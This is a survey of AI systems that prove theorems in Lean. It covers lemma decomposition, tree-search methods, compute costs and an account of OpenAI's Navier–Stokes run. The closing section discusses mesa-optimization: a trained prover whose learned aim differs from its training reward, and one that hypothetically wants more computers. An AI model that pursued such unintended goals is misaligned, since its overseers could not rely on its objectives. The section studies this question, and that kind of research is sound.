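According to Aristotle's developers, an attempt fails either because the strategy can't work or because the strategy is sound but its lemmas are still too big for the search program. In step 6, they instruct the model to consider both possibilities. Between rounds, Aristotle can retrain the search program's model on its attempts at the theorem and the lemmas, so that work on one plan helps with lemmas from another.

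Aristotle solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and the process above solved the other four. People translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, but Aristotle translated all of its own lemmas.

Aristotle's proofs contain some inventions. Problem 3 asks about functions f on the positive whole numbers that satisfy a divisibility condition. Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1, which the problem never mentions, and used this set in several lemmas. On Problem 4, its informal proof was useful despite a mistake. The proof confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that keeps decreasing, but Aristotle kept the main idea and fixed the mistake while writing the formal proof.

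It is harder to tell how much of the success came from the lemmas. The developers report that using lemmas meaningfully improved on search alone, but the main text gives no figure. They note that ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which writes whole proofs instead of searching tactic by tactic, also uses lemmas and reached the same level. This suggests that decomposition is important, though both systems also had large models and a lot of computing time.

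### When to split and what to revise

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) sets all the subgoals before trying to prove any. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, writes a Lean skeleton of `have` statements, each followed by `sorry`, a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement without proof. A much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, then tries to prove each statement, with the earlier ones available as assumptions. If it proves them all, the pieces form a complete proof.

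DeepSeek used this process mainly to produce training data. It collected hundreds of problems that the small model couldn't solve directly but could solve in pieces, and combined each finished proof with DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning. It then trained a single 671-billion-parameter model on the results and continued with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. During RL, the model's proofs often didn't follow its own plans. Ren and colleagues therefore added a penalty early in RL for leaving out planned lemmas, and report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. This suggests that the plans helped the model prove theorems.

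The final model had 8,192 attempts at each of the 244 problems in the MiniF2F test set, which come mostly from school competitions, and solved 88.9% of them. It solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection based on a hard undergraduate competition. Newer systems score far higher on both.

Hilbert, the system in *Hilbert* (2025), splits problems recursively. In one example, the problem is to find n such that 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number. The first three fractions add up to 41/42, so the sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n). If this is a whole number k, then 41n + 42 = 42nk, which is only possible for k = 1, and so n = 42. Hilbert proves the formula for the sum and the claim about k as separate lemmas. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had failed on this problem 8,196 times, and Hilbert solved it with one layer of decomposition. But Hilbert proved the lemmas with a different prover, Goedel-Prover-V2,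 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decomposition.

*MechMath* (2026) describes a system that splits a proof at the steps where an attempt failed. A prover writes out the whole proof and spends several rounds correcting the errors that Lean reports. A program then replaces each step that still fails with `sorry`, and that step becomes a new subgoal. This avoids planning for difficulties that never arise, but it commits the system to the outline of the failed attempt, which may itself be wrong.

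*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) can change its outline. It keeps a written plan that lists each statement with its proof sketch, the statements it depends on and whether it has been proved. One type of agent edits the plan, another writes Lean for one statement at a time, and a third checks the results by answering yes-or-no questions about them. If a proof attempt fails, the checking agent first considers whether the statement is true and then whether it needs splitting. When the plan changes, every statement that depended on the changed part goes back on the list of statements to prove.

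Li and colleagues describe a run on Burnside's theorem about permutation groups of prime degree. The initial plan had six statements. The Lean agent proved four of them. Its code for a fifth compiled, but a check showed that it proved a weaker statement than planned. A later check showed that another lemma was false because it lacked a hypothesis. The plan grew to 12 statements, then 21, then 32, before the system proved the remaining ones from the bottom up.

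MerLean-Prover solved 10 of the 23 problems in FormalQualBench, a set of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, though one of the ten took longer than the four-hour limit. The best published open-source system had solved eight. The ten proofs cost $1,183 in total. MerLean-Prover also solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition.

*Maestro* (2026) gives a coordinating model a similar set of options. The model can split a theorem, restate a lemma, withdraw a proof, or look for a different plan for the current theorem or one higher in the decomposition. It can also have a decomposition prepared while a prover tries to prove the whole statement directly, and switch if the direct attempt makes no progress, so it doesn't have to identify in advance which statements need splitting.

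### Learning to plan from finished proofs

Explaining the idea behind a proof is usually easier than finding the proof. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, preprint, October 2026) proposes using this to train better planners. The paper calls a plan written at several levels of detail a *hierarchy*. Its version for Lean has two levels, a paragraph-length plan and a one-sentence idea, both in ordinary language. For the formula 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2, for example, the idea could be "use induction on m", and the plan could explain what to add in the induction step.

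A single language model learns three tasks. In *hindsight*, it reads a theorem with its finished proof and writes the detailed plan, then compresses it into the short idea. In *foresight*, it sees only the theorem and goes the other way, from the short idea to the detailed plan. In *solving*, it receives the theorem and a plan and proposes tactics for a search. The training loop repeats these steps:

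1. Take a theorem with a known proof, and generate several candidate hierarchies in hindsight.
2. Hide the proof, and let the solver attempt the theorem several times with each hierarchy.
3. Score each hierarchy by r + η/ℓ, where r is the share of successful attempts, ℓ is the average length of the proofs found and η is a constant. Subtract a penalty if the short idea is not sufficiently shorter than the detailed plan.
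4. Keep the best hierarchy if its score is high enough, together with the shortest proof that the solver found with it.
5. Train the model on all three tasks with the examples kept, and use the updated model in the next round.

A plan written after the fact may depend on things nobody could have known at the start. An instruction such as "apply lemma X at step 9" doesn't help a model that hasn't yet discovered why step 9 arises. The prompts therefore request plans that someone could have followed knowing only the theorem. Hiding the proof in step 2 tests whether a plan helps the solver, but not whether anyone could have thought of the plan in advance.

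Simon and colleagues have written the software and prepared 50,523 proofs from Mathlib. A separate model supplies the first plans for 15,000 of these, and the other 35,523 are for the training loop. They have not yet reported any experiments, but they propose to compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning on similar amounts of data and computing time. They also warn that the model could learn to ignore the plans and solve theorems directly, in which case a plan could score highly without having helped.

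They also specify a version for fields without a proof checker, which adds the model's hindsight plans to the training data without using the solver to filter out bad ones. Results from that version would be more relevant to real-world planning than results from the Lean version, since finished projects rarely come with a reliable way to test an alternative plan.

*daVinci-Prover* (November 2026) also treats decomposition as a skill to train. Its training data includes examples of breaking proofs into lemmas and putting them back together, searching, diagnosing errors and checking one's own work.

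### How decompositions fail

The kernel will reject any proof of a false lemma, but the prover can waste much of its search budget looking for one. A false lemma can also make a bad plan look good, because stronger assumptions make the rest of a proof easier, and an assumption that contradicts the others makes it trivial. A planner that scores plans by how easily the theorem follows from the lemmas will therefore tend to favor lemmas that are too strong, including false ones.

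Aristotle's search program can try to prove the negation of an open goal, and it drops the goal if it finds a proof. When Harmonic ran it on a few chapters of the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave counterexamples. MechMath looks for obvious counterexamples and missing hypotheses before it accepts a subgoal.

A lemma can also be true but no easier to prove than the theorem. In the extreme case, a planner restates the theorem in slightly different words. Lean accepts the immediate proof of the theorem from this lemma, but the prover is no closer to a complete proof. A milder version is common in human mathematics, where a proof has ten routine lemmas and one that contains all the difficulty. When a prover fails to prove a lemma, the failure doesn't show whether the lemma is false, too hard, or provable with another minute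 of search.

Even a good decomposition can be unsuitable for a particular prover. In *Planner + Generator Trend in Recent-ish NTP models*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Jiang (2025) noticed that many systems use a general model to plan and a separate one to write the Lean proofs. Jiang's intuition was that a planner without information about the other model's abilities can't choose the plan that will be easiest to carry out, but Jiang had no experiment to support this.

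When Li and colleagues ran MerLean-Prover on the Banach–Stone theorem, its plans normally ended up with about 16 statements, and the runs took just under four hours. In one pilot run, the plan grew to 58 statements and the run took 17 hours. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the system had chosen a route for which Mathlib had few suitable lemmas, so it had to prove many basic facts along the way. A mathematician working by hand might have thought the two routes equally good.

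Developers have tried several remedies. Quarry considers difficulty when choosing which decomposition to try first. DeepSeek trained one model to do both the planning and the proving. Aristotle adjusts the prover to the plan by retraining it on the lemmas it is currently working on. All three rely on fast, plentiful feedback about which subgoals the prover can reach.

### Planning skill and mathematical knowledge

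Part of decomposition looks like a general skill. Splitting the parts that are too hard, keeping what works and revising the rest is a good approach both to proving theorems and to renovating a house. MerLean-Prover does this with a Claude model that Li and colleagues did not fine-tune for the purpose, and DeepSeek-V3 was also a general-purpose model when it wrote its proof skeletons. But both models were trained on a great deal of mathematics, and they may be good at splitting theorems only because that training included thousands of examples.

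Success also depends on the model following the procedure. Li and colleagues ran the same system on four problems with two smaller models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Sonnet solved all four, usually much more slowly than the default model, Opus. Haiku solved only the two short ones. On one of these, Haiku needed a plan with nine statements and over four and a half hours, while Opus needed three statements and 16 minutes. The procedure was identical, so the difference came from what the models knew or how well they reasoned, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

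Success also depends heavily on knowing the library. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that starts from Mathlib entries resembling the problem and follows their dependencies to find useful lemmas. Giving a prover this tool raised its success rate by as much as 40%, without any change to the underlying model. Finding the right lemmas is still difficult. In a test on 69 research-level theorems, the tool's top 50 results contained everything needed for at least one known proof only 44.2% of the time.

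A planner that knows the library can choose a subgoal that is one step from an existing theorem instead of a more elegant subgoal that would need 40 new lemmas. An experienced builder similarly designs a house around the parts her suppliers have in stock.

Aristotle's work on Tao's analysis textbook is evidence that provers can handle definitions other than Mathlib's. The book defines integers and sets in its own way, and Aristotle still proved every true exercise it was given. But analysis is well represented in models' training data, so this is little evidence of how provers would handle subjects outside mathematics.

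Lean also makes decomposition easier than it is elsewhere. If a skeleton includes a real proof of its last step, Lean can confirm that the subgoals are sufficient before the prover fills any gaps. The only remaining question is whether each subgoal is provable. Someone planning a product launch can list milestones, but can't find out in advance whether reaching all of them will make anyone buy the product.

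## How provers divide search effort and backtrack

Even with a good set of subgoals, a prover can try only a small fraction of the possible tactic sequences within its search budget, which may be measured in samples, state expansions or computing time. It therefore needs a rule for choosing which to try next.

A prover *expands* a proof state by getting several tactics from its policy, running each in Lean and recording the resulting proof states. Lean rejects invalid tactics immediately. Search methods differ mainly in how they pick the next state to expand.

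### Best-first search

Best-first search scores every unexpanded state and always expands the one with the highest score. A common score is the product of the probabilities that the policy assigned to the tactics leading to the state. Suppose the policy gives one tactic a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. The search first expands the state that the 0.6 tactic produces. If the best tactic there has a probability of 0.4, the resulting state scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the search goes back and expands the state that scored 0.3, even though no tactic has failed.

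This kind of score penalizes long proofs because the product shrinks with every step. A state ten tactics deep scores only 0.028 even if every tactic had a probability of 0.7, so the search would first expand a state reached by a single tactic with a probability of 0.03. The scores also never change, so if 50 states below a promising tactic turn out to be useless, the search still ranks the remaining states there as it did before.

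Best-first search can still work very well if the policy is good. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) reports that BFS-Prover, which uses this method, solved 72.95% of the MiniF2F test problems, and that a later version with 32 billion parameters solved 86.1%. BFS-Prover's developers argue that simple best-first search can beat more elaborate methods when the policy is a large pretrained language model. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether this also holds for provers that search each open goal separately and use a trained value function to estimate how promising a state is.

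### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search uses what it finds deeper in the tree to correct its earlier preferences. It repeats four steps until it finds a proof or runs out of budget:

1. *Selection.* Start from the theorem and follow the tactic with the highest score at each state, until reaching a state that the search hasn't expanded.
2. *Expansion.* Ask the policy for tactics there and run them in Lean.
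3. *Evaluation.* Use the value function to estimate how promising the state is.
4. *Back-propagation.* Add this estimate to the running totals of every tactic on the path back to the theorem.

A widely used score for the selection step is

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found below this tactic so far. P is the probability the policy gives the tactic. N counts how often the search has chosen any tactic at this state, and n counts how often it has chosen this one. The developers set the constant c, and a larger c moves effort toward tactics the search has rarely tried.

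Take a state where the search has made 16 choices among three tactics, with c = 1:

| Tactic | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/13 ≈ 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.30 |

The search tries B next, even though the policy gave A twice the probability. If the next two visits to B both return a value of 0, B's average drops to 0.18 and its score to 0.392, just below A's new score of 0.396, so the search returns to A. It may still come back to B later, because B's second term grows each time the search picks something else.

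Board-game programs use the same kind of search, but a chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, while the number of possible tactics in a proof is infinite. The search can try only the tactics that the policy suggests. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues point out in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* that if all of these fail, the search has no information about where to look for better ones. One remedy is to generate more tactics from the policy at states that the search has already expanded. A prover also has the advantage that it can keep revising its first tactic until the search budget runs out, whereas a chess program must commit to a move before its opponent replies.

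### Values where every subgoal needs a proof

When a tactic creates several open goals, the search must combine their values into one. HyperTree Proof Search, which Meta introduced in 2022, treats each value as the probability that the prover can close that goal, and multiplies these probabilities. In the earlier example, five goals at 0.9 each gave about 0.59.

Because the search multiplies the estimated values of a tactic's subgoals, one subgoal that looks nearly impossible is enough to make the whole tactic unattractive. In an example from Lample and colleagues, a tactic has an average value of 0.5 after one visit. On the second visit, the search estimates the values of its two subgoals at 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, which lowers the tactic's average to 0.27.

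Multiplying the subgoals' probabilities is correct only if the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues say they assume for simplicity. If five subgoals all depend on the same missing lemma, and the prover has a 0.9 chance of finding it, its chance of closing all five is close to 0.9. The product rule would still give 0.59, and the prover would search elsewhere.

AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, uses a different rule. It estimates how many tactics remain, expresses this as a negative number, and gives a group of subgoals the value of its hardest member. The longest branch therefore determines the value of the whole proof (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*). Suppose one tactic leaves five subgoals, each three tactics from completion, and another leaves a single subgoal that needs five. Counting the initial tactic, AlphaProof values the first option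 at –4 and the second at –6, so it favors the first, even though that proof takes 16 tactics in total and the other takes six. Under the product rule, five subgoals valued at 0.9 each would score lower than a single subgoal valued at 0.7.

HyperTree Proof Search follows all of a tactic's subgoals at once, so each pass through the tree selects a candidate proof of the whole goal, with some gaps left to fill. This is practical because most tactics create only one or two subgoals. AlphaProof instead follows only the subgoal with the worst value. If that subgoal turns out to be impossible, the prover has done little work on the easier ones.

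HyperTree Proof Search also trains its own value function. After a search, solved goals become training examples with a value of 1, and goals where every tactic failed get 0. Goals it visited often but didn't settle get the average value from the search. Meta's model proved 65.4% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems after training on human proofs alone. Further training, which included attempts at those same theorems without their proofs, raised this to the 82.6% that Tegmark and Omohundro cite.

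In Lean the gain was smaller. With 64 attempts per problem, the success rate on the MiniF2F test set rose from 35.3% to 41.0%. Additional computing also helped only a little. One version reached 38.9% after 230 days of computing on an A100 graphics chip, and another reached 40.6% after 1,620 days.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines tree search with a very large amount of practice. Its network reads a Lean proof state and produces the policy's suggested tactics and a value. Chen and Jiang describe three stages of training. The network first learned from general text about code and mathematics, then learned to imitate tactics from human-written Mathlib proofs. Finally, it practiced by reinforcement learning, with a reward of –1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs received a higher total reward.

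Practice on this scale needs far more problems than people have written in Lean, so Google DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation is useful for practice, because it is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. A scheduling program favored problems that AlphaProof hadn't solved or had solved only some of the time, and allowed more search on those it repeatedly failed to solve. Each successful proof became training data for the network.

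For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also uses *test-time reinforcement learning*. A language model generates many variants of the target problem by dropping a condition, generalizing the problem, changing an assumption slightly, or moving the problem to a similar setting. AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the target together. Similarly, someone stuck on a problem about all whole numbers might first try it for even numbers, hoping to find a trick that works for the rest.

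In *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2024) suggested why retraining on attempts at the current theorem might be so powerful. Independent attempts at a proof waste effort because nothing learned in one attempt carries over to the next. Tree search is somewhat better, since different attempts share their opening steps, but finding a trick that works in one branch doesn't make the policy more likely to suggest it in another. Training changes the policy, so it can affect every branch. Rute wrote this before the details of AlphaProof were public. Harmonic's Aristotle also retrains this way.

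Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three, including the competition's hardest. Chen and Jiang explain that AlphaGeometry 2 was given the geometry problem because Mathlib had too little of the relevant geometry. Human contestants have nine hours in total, but AlphaProof's result took several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025).

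Kripner and Straka list the reported computing use in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Translating the practice problems took 100,000 TPU-days, and the main reinforcement learning took another 80,000. Test-time training added 500 TPU-days for each problem. Chen and Jiang mention only "several TPU-days" per problem, but Kripner and Straka's figure is probably better because it comes from an itemized breakdown.

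Test-time training also made AlphaProof more specialized, which matters for the claim that planning skill isn't tied to a domain. AlphaProof had already practiced on a vast range of mathematics when it received a new problem. If it still needed hundreds of chip-days of training on closely related problems, then its general training had not given it a method that was sufficient for hard problems.

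### A bonus for reaching new states

A prover usually gets no reward until a proof is complete, so early in a hard search every branch may look equally worthless. AlphaProof relies on its value function to tell them apart. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards the search whenever it reaches a new proof state.

Their model writes whole proofs. When Lean reports an error, a program cuts the proof off at that point and adds each tactic before the error to a tree. The search then picks a state in the tree, which need not be the last one, and gives the model the proof up to that state together with Lean's current list of open goals. The model writes a new ending, and the reward is 1 if this adds at least one new state to the tree and 0 otherwise.

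The search selects a state with a formula that resembles the earlier one:

score = Q + √(2 ln N / n).

Here Q is the average rate at which a choice has led to new states. The formula omits the policy's probability P, though the model's probabilities still affect which endings it writes. New states become harder to find as the tree grows, so old successes would make a nearly exhausted branch look better than it is. Xin and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of each result by 1% with every later visit to the same choice, in Q and in both counts. A result from 100 visits ago counts about 37% as much as a new one.

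They compared this search with independent sampling on MiniF2F, with the same model and the same number of generated proofs or proof endings per problem:

| Generations per problem | Independent proofs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 60.2% | 62.7% |

Tree search made no measurable difference at 3,200 generations and added 2.5 percentage points at 102,400. The model solved 51.6% of the problems with only 128 independent proof attempts each, and a very large search budget added about 11 points. Most of its success therefore came from proofs it could already write without a large search.

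New states are only a rough measure of progress, because a prover can keep producing them by rewriting an equation in pointless ways. Many provers do something like this even without a bonus. For example, Kripner and Straka's prover, NanoProof, found a 30-tactic proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), in which most of the tactics moved terms around or changed signs. A clean-up program reduced the proof to three tactics. In a representative training run, the program shortened 59% of proofs longer than one tactic. Lean accepts a valid proof however roundabout it is, which is another reason not to judge planning by the length of a proof.

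### Three kinds of backtracking

Provers abandon work at several levels, and the trained model isn't always what makes the decision.

| What the prover abandons | Where it resumes | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence of tactics | An earlier proof state | Hand-written search code, using the model's estimates |
| Part of a written proof | The text around the error | Search code, the model or both |
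| A plan or set of lemmas | An earlier plan or a new one | Usually a language model, sometimes a person |

*Restoring an earlier proof state* is the least wasteful way to backtrack. The tool in *LeanTree* (2025) lets a search program restart from any intermediate state, so a bad tactic wastes only the time the prover spent on it. HyperTree Proof Search, AlphaProof and NanoProof all backtrack in this way. Their networks supply P and the value estimates, but a short formula written by people determines when to leave a branch and where to go next. The search would backtrack even if the network's estimates were random, though at the wrong times. So even when a prover recovers from thousands of dead ends, its network may never have learned how to recover from them.

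*Revising a written proof* involves the model more. In DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, code chooses where to cut the proof and the model writes a new ending. Everything after the first error is lost, even if a later part was correct. MechMath avoids this loss by keeping the outline of the failed attempt. To correct a proof, its model has to judge, without a formula, whether an error message points to a misspelled lemma or a mistake in the argument, which may be many lines before the line where Lean reports the error.

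*Dropping a whole plan* is the hardest to do well, because failure to prove a lemma doesn't show whether the plan is wrong. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, a system with a separate agent for this decision. After a failure, the agent tests concrete cases for a counterexample, since the goal may be false. The goal may also be true but take a lot of effort to prove by the current route, so the agent compares the expected effort of continuing with that of switching, which includes checking old work again.

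Once the agent decides to abandon a route, ordinary code helps preserve work that is still valid. CoCo-Prover keeps a graph of which results depend on which others. If the third lemma turns out to be false, the system discards the fifth and sixth lemmas if they use it, but keeps the fourth if it doesn't. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to switch routes is the language model's judgment and comes with no guarantee. A route that seems to need less work may also be less likely to succeed.

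People face the same choice when a project goes badly, and dropping a plan resembles ordinary planning more than restoring a saved state does. But the systems that drop plans mostly rely on general-purpose language models, which could have learned to reconsider a plan from almost any kind of text.

### What provers spend in 2026

Search budgets now differ by a factor of many thousands. NanoProof, from Charles University in Prague, is near the bottom of the range. Its billion-parameter network was trained from scratch, with 16.3 hours of supervised training on four A100 chips and another 45 hours of reinforcement learning on four AMD accelerators. It solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each and 512 search iterations per attempt. The final evaluation took 11 hours.

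Kripner and Straka estimate that this was about 90 times less computation than HyperTree Proof Search needed for a lower score, and 63,000 times less than AlphaProof's total. The comparison with AlphaProof overstates NanoProof's advantage, because AlphaProof's total includes translating its practice problems, whereas NanoProof used about 97,000 statements that another project had already translated with an unknown amount of computation. The ratio falls to 17,000 if only AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning is counted. AlphaProof also solves much harder problems, and Kripner and Straka say NanoProof isn't strong enough for olympiad problems.

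Some of NanoProof's efficiency comes from avoiding repetition. In one representative run, the search discarded 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal already on the path. At 32% of states, the policy suggested the same tactic more than once. Forcing some variety in the first word or symbol of the suggestions raised the success rate on the validation problems by 2.0 percentage points when the search had only 16 iterations.

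A prover with a larger model can need less compute to prove a new theorem, because a strong pretrained model reduces the search required. Kripner and Straka cite a success rate of 88.1% on MiniF2F for Goedel-Prover-V2 with only 32 attempts per problem, and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. However, both build on large language models, whose original training took far more compute than all of NanoProof.

CoCo-Prover treats deciding how much effort to put into each proof as part of the problem. It proves that programs meet their specifications, and Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would need very large numbers of such proofs. One piece of software can require hundreds. Most are routine, but a few depend on a fact that appears in neither the code nor the specification, such as a property that stays true every time a loop repeats. A prover that puts the same effort into every proof therefore wastes most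 of that effort.

Yao and colleagues score a run as

1 if the prover finishes, or 0 if it doesn't, minus λC,

where C is the total cost in money and λ sets how much cost matters. For example, if λ is 0.01 per dollar, an action that costs an extra $5 is worth taking if it raises the chance of finishing by ten percentage points, since 0.10 – 0.05 is positive. Nobody can calculate the best action exactly, because that would require knowing how every possible attempt would turn out.

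CoCo-Prover therefore uses a language model as a *router*. It picks a group of open goals, one of four specialists and a level of effort. One specialist runs standard tactics without any language model, one writes proofs, one proposes lemmas, and the fourth is the agent that decides whether to backtrack. The router starts with the instruction to prefer the action that uses fewer resources if two are equally likely to leave the task solvable. It can revise its instructions as results come in.

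Taking a more expensive action can sometimes lower the total cost of a proof. Suppose four open goals would each cost $2 to prove directly, for a total of $8. A helper lemma that costs $3 to prove might reduce the cost of each goal to 50 cents, for a total of $5 including the lemma. The router has to evaluate all four goals together to identify this saving.

In tests on five sets of program-verification problems, CoCo-Prover solved at least as large a share as any competing system. With the strongest language model in the comparison, it cost up to 30.9% less than the best competitor. This saving is useful but modest compared with the differences due to the choice of model and the difficulty of the theorem.

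### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI put far more effort into the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Metz's New York Times article, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, described the run as 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. Both numbers appear in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), but they don't mean that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours.

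OpenAI launched its first agents on 1 September and divided them among all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others. The 88 hours run from that launch to the discovery of the proof on 5 September. A group of nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes only after that. Since the Euler group can't have started before the first launch, this larger effort had at most about 38 hours. The group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents running at once, and other groups were also working on the problem.

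GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it, bringing the total to 105 hours, or about four days and nine hours. "Under four days" is therefore correct for the discovery of the proof but not for the checked version. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the launch of the agents to 28 August, but OpenAI says it began training the underlying model on that date.

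The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text, on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems combined. Willison, a software and AI blogger, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. This fits what OpenAI executives said, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". The real cost could be quite different, because the agents used an unreleased model with no public price.

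People made several of the most important decisions about where to search. OpenAI's staff asked some groups of agents for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down. They judged from the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem, so they moved the agents to it and gave them the Euler solution to work from. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that later succeeded. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI's account doesn't explain how they divided the work within a group or decided to abandon an approach.

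## What a prover optimizes and whether it has goals outside the proof

OpenAI's staff picked the Navier–Stokes problem and told the agents to solve it. People use the word "objective" for three different things, which makes it hard to discuss whether a prover could also have aims of its own.

In Lean, a search succeeds when no open goals remain and the kernel accepts the proof. People write the test for this *end condition* into the search program, and training doesn't change it.

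The *training reward* is the score that training adjusts the network to increase. It can differ from the end condition. AlphaProof's search accepts any valid proof, but its training subtracted a point for every tactic, which favored short proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training penalized proofs that left out lemmas from the model's plan, although the kernel doesn't check for those lemmas.

The *learned aim* is whatever the trained network pursues, if it pursues anything. Nobody writes this aim down, since training just adjusts the network until its outputs score well, and several different aims can produce the same outputs.

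*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the training reward the base objective and the learned aim the mesa-objective. It describes a hypothetical agent rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, when every door in training is red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave the same way in training. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, an agent that looks for red things would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of the door.

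Something similar could happen in Lean. Suppose that for every theorem in training, the tactics that lead to a proof also shorten the proof state. A network that aims to close the open goals and a network that aims to shorten the proof state would then choose the same tactics and earn the same rewards. Now suppose both networks have to prove that √2 is irrational. The proof depends on the step `have : Even a`, which adds an open goal and makes the proof state longer. The network that aims to close the open goals might take this step, but the one that aims to shorten the proof state would avoid it. The end condition and the reward for a proof are the same for both networks.

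Both of these aims concern only text inside Lean. A learned aim can therefore differ from the training reward without being a real-world goal.

### When a system counts as having a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. It works well for AlphaProof inside Lean. Someone who knows nothing about AlphaProof's network can predict that it will usually put more effort into tactics that lead toward a proof. Assuming that it also wants more computers wouldn't improve any prediction about its next tactic.

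The goal that best describes a language-model prover's behavior depends on the prompt. While the model is writing Lean, we can predict much of what it does by assuming it is trying to prove the theorem. If someone then asks the same model for a travel itinerary, it writes one. The goal seems to belong to the model together with its instructions, so it may not describe the model's behavior outside Lean.

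MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). They start from a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. For each average score that a policy could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. Call these policies m. They represent agents that pursue the same score with different degrees of competence. Then

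MEG = the maximum over m of E[ Σ ( log m(a | x) − log(1/k) ) ],

where x is what the system observes, a is the action it takes and k is the number of actions available. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behavior. The first logarithm measures how well m predicts the system's actions, and the second measures how well a random guess would do.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right and heads toward a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The policy that best predicts the mouse also does this with probability 0.8. It predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always heads toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

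For a prover, suppose the policy suggests four tactics and only one of them closes the open goal. If it picks that tactic 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, its MEG for closing the goal is

0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.1 + log 4 ≈ 0.45,

out of a maximum of 1.39. A prover is an unusually convenient subject for this measure. Computing MEG requires running many different policies in the same environment, which is easy in Lean and impractical in most of the real world.

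Success at an easy task is little evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a grid and found that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) fell as they enlarged the target from one square to four. The policies still looked strongly directed at the *nearest* target squares, because they always went there. Similarly, a prover that closes every inequality with one favorite tactic could look more directed at using that tactic than at proving inequalities.

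MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. A prover's first ten tactics affect its success only through the proof state they lead to, so its choice of those tactics can't show whether it is pursuing the theorem or just the subgoal of reaching that state.

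MEG is zero for anything the system cannot affect. If nothing a prover does in Lean can change how many computers exist, its MEG for acquiring computers is zero. The same would be true of a network that would buy computers if it had the chance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes a similar objection with a maze that contains no cheese. A mouse that wants cheese has no better strategy than wandering, so nobody can tell it apart from a mouse that doesn't want any.

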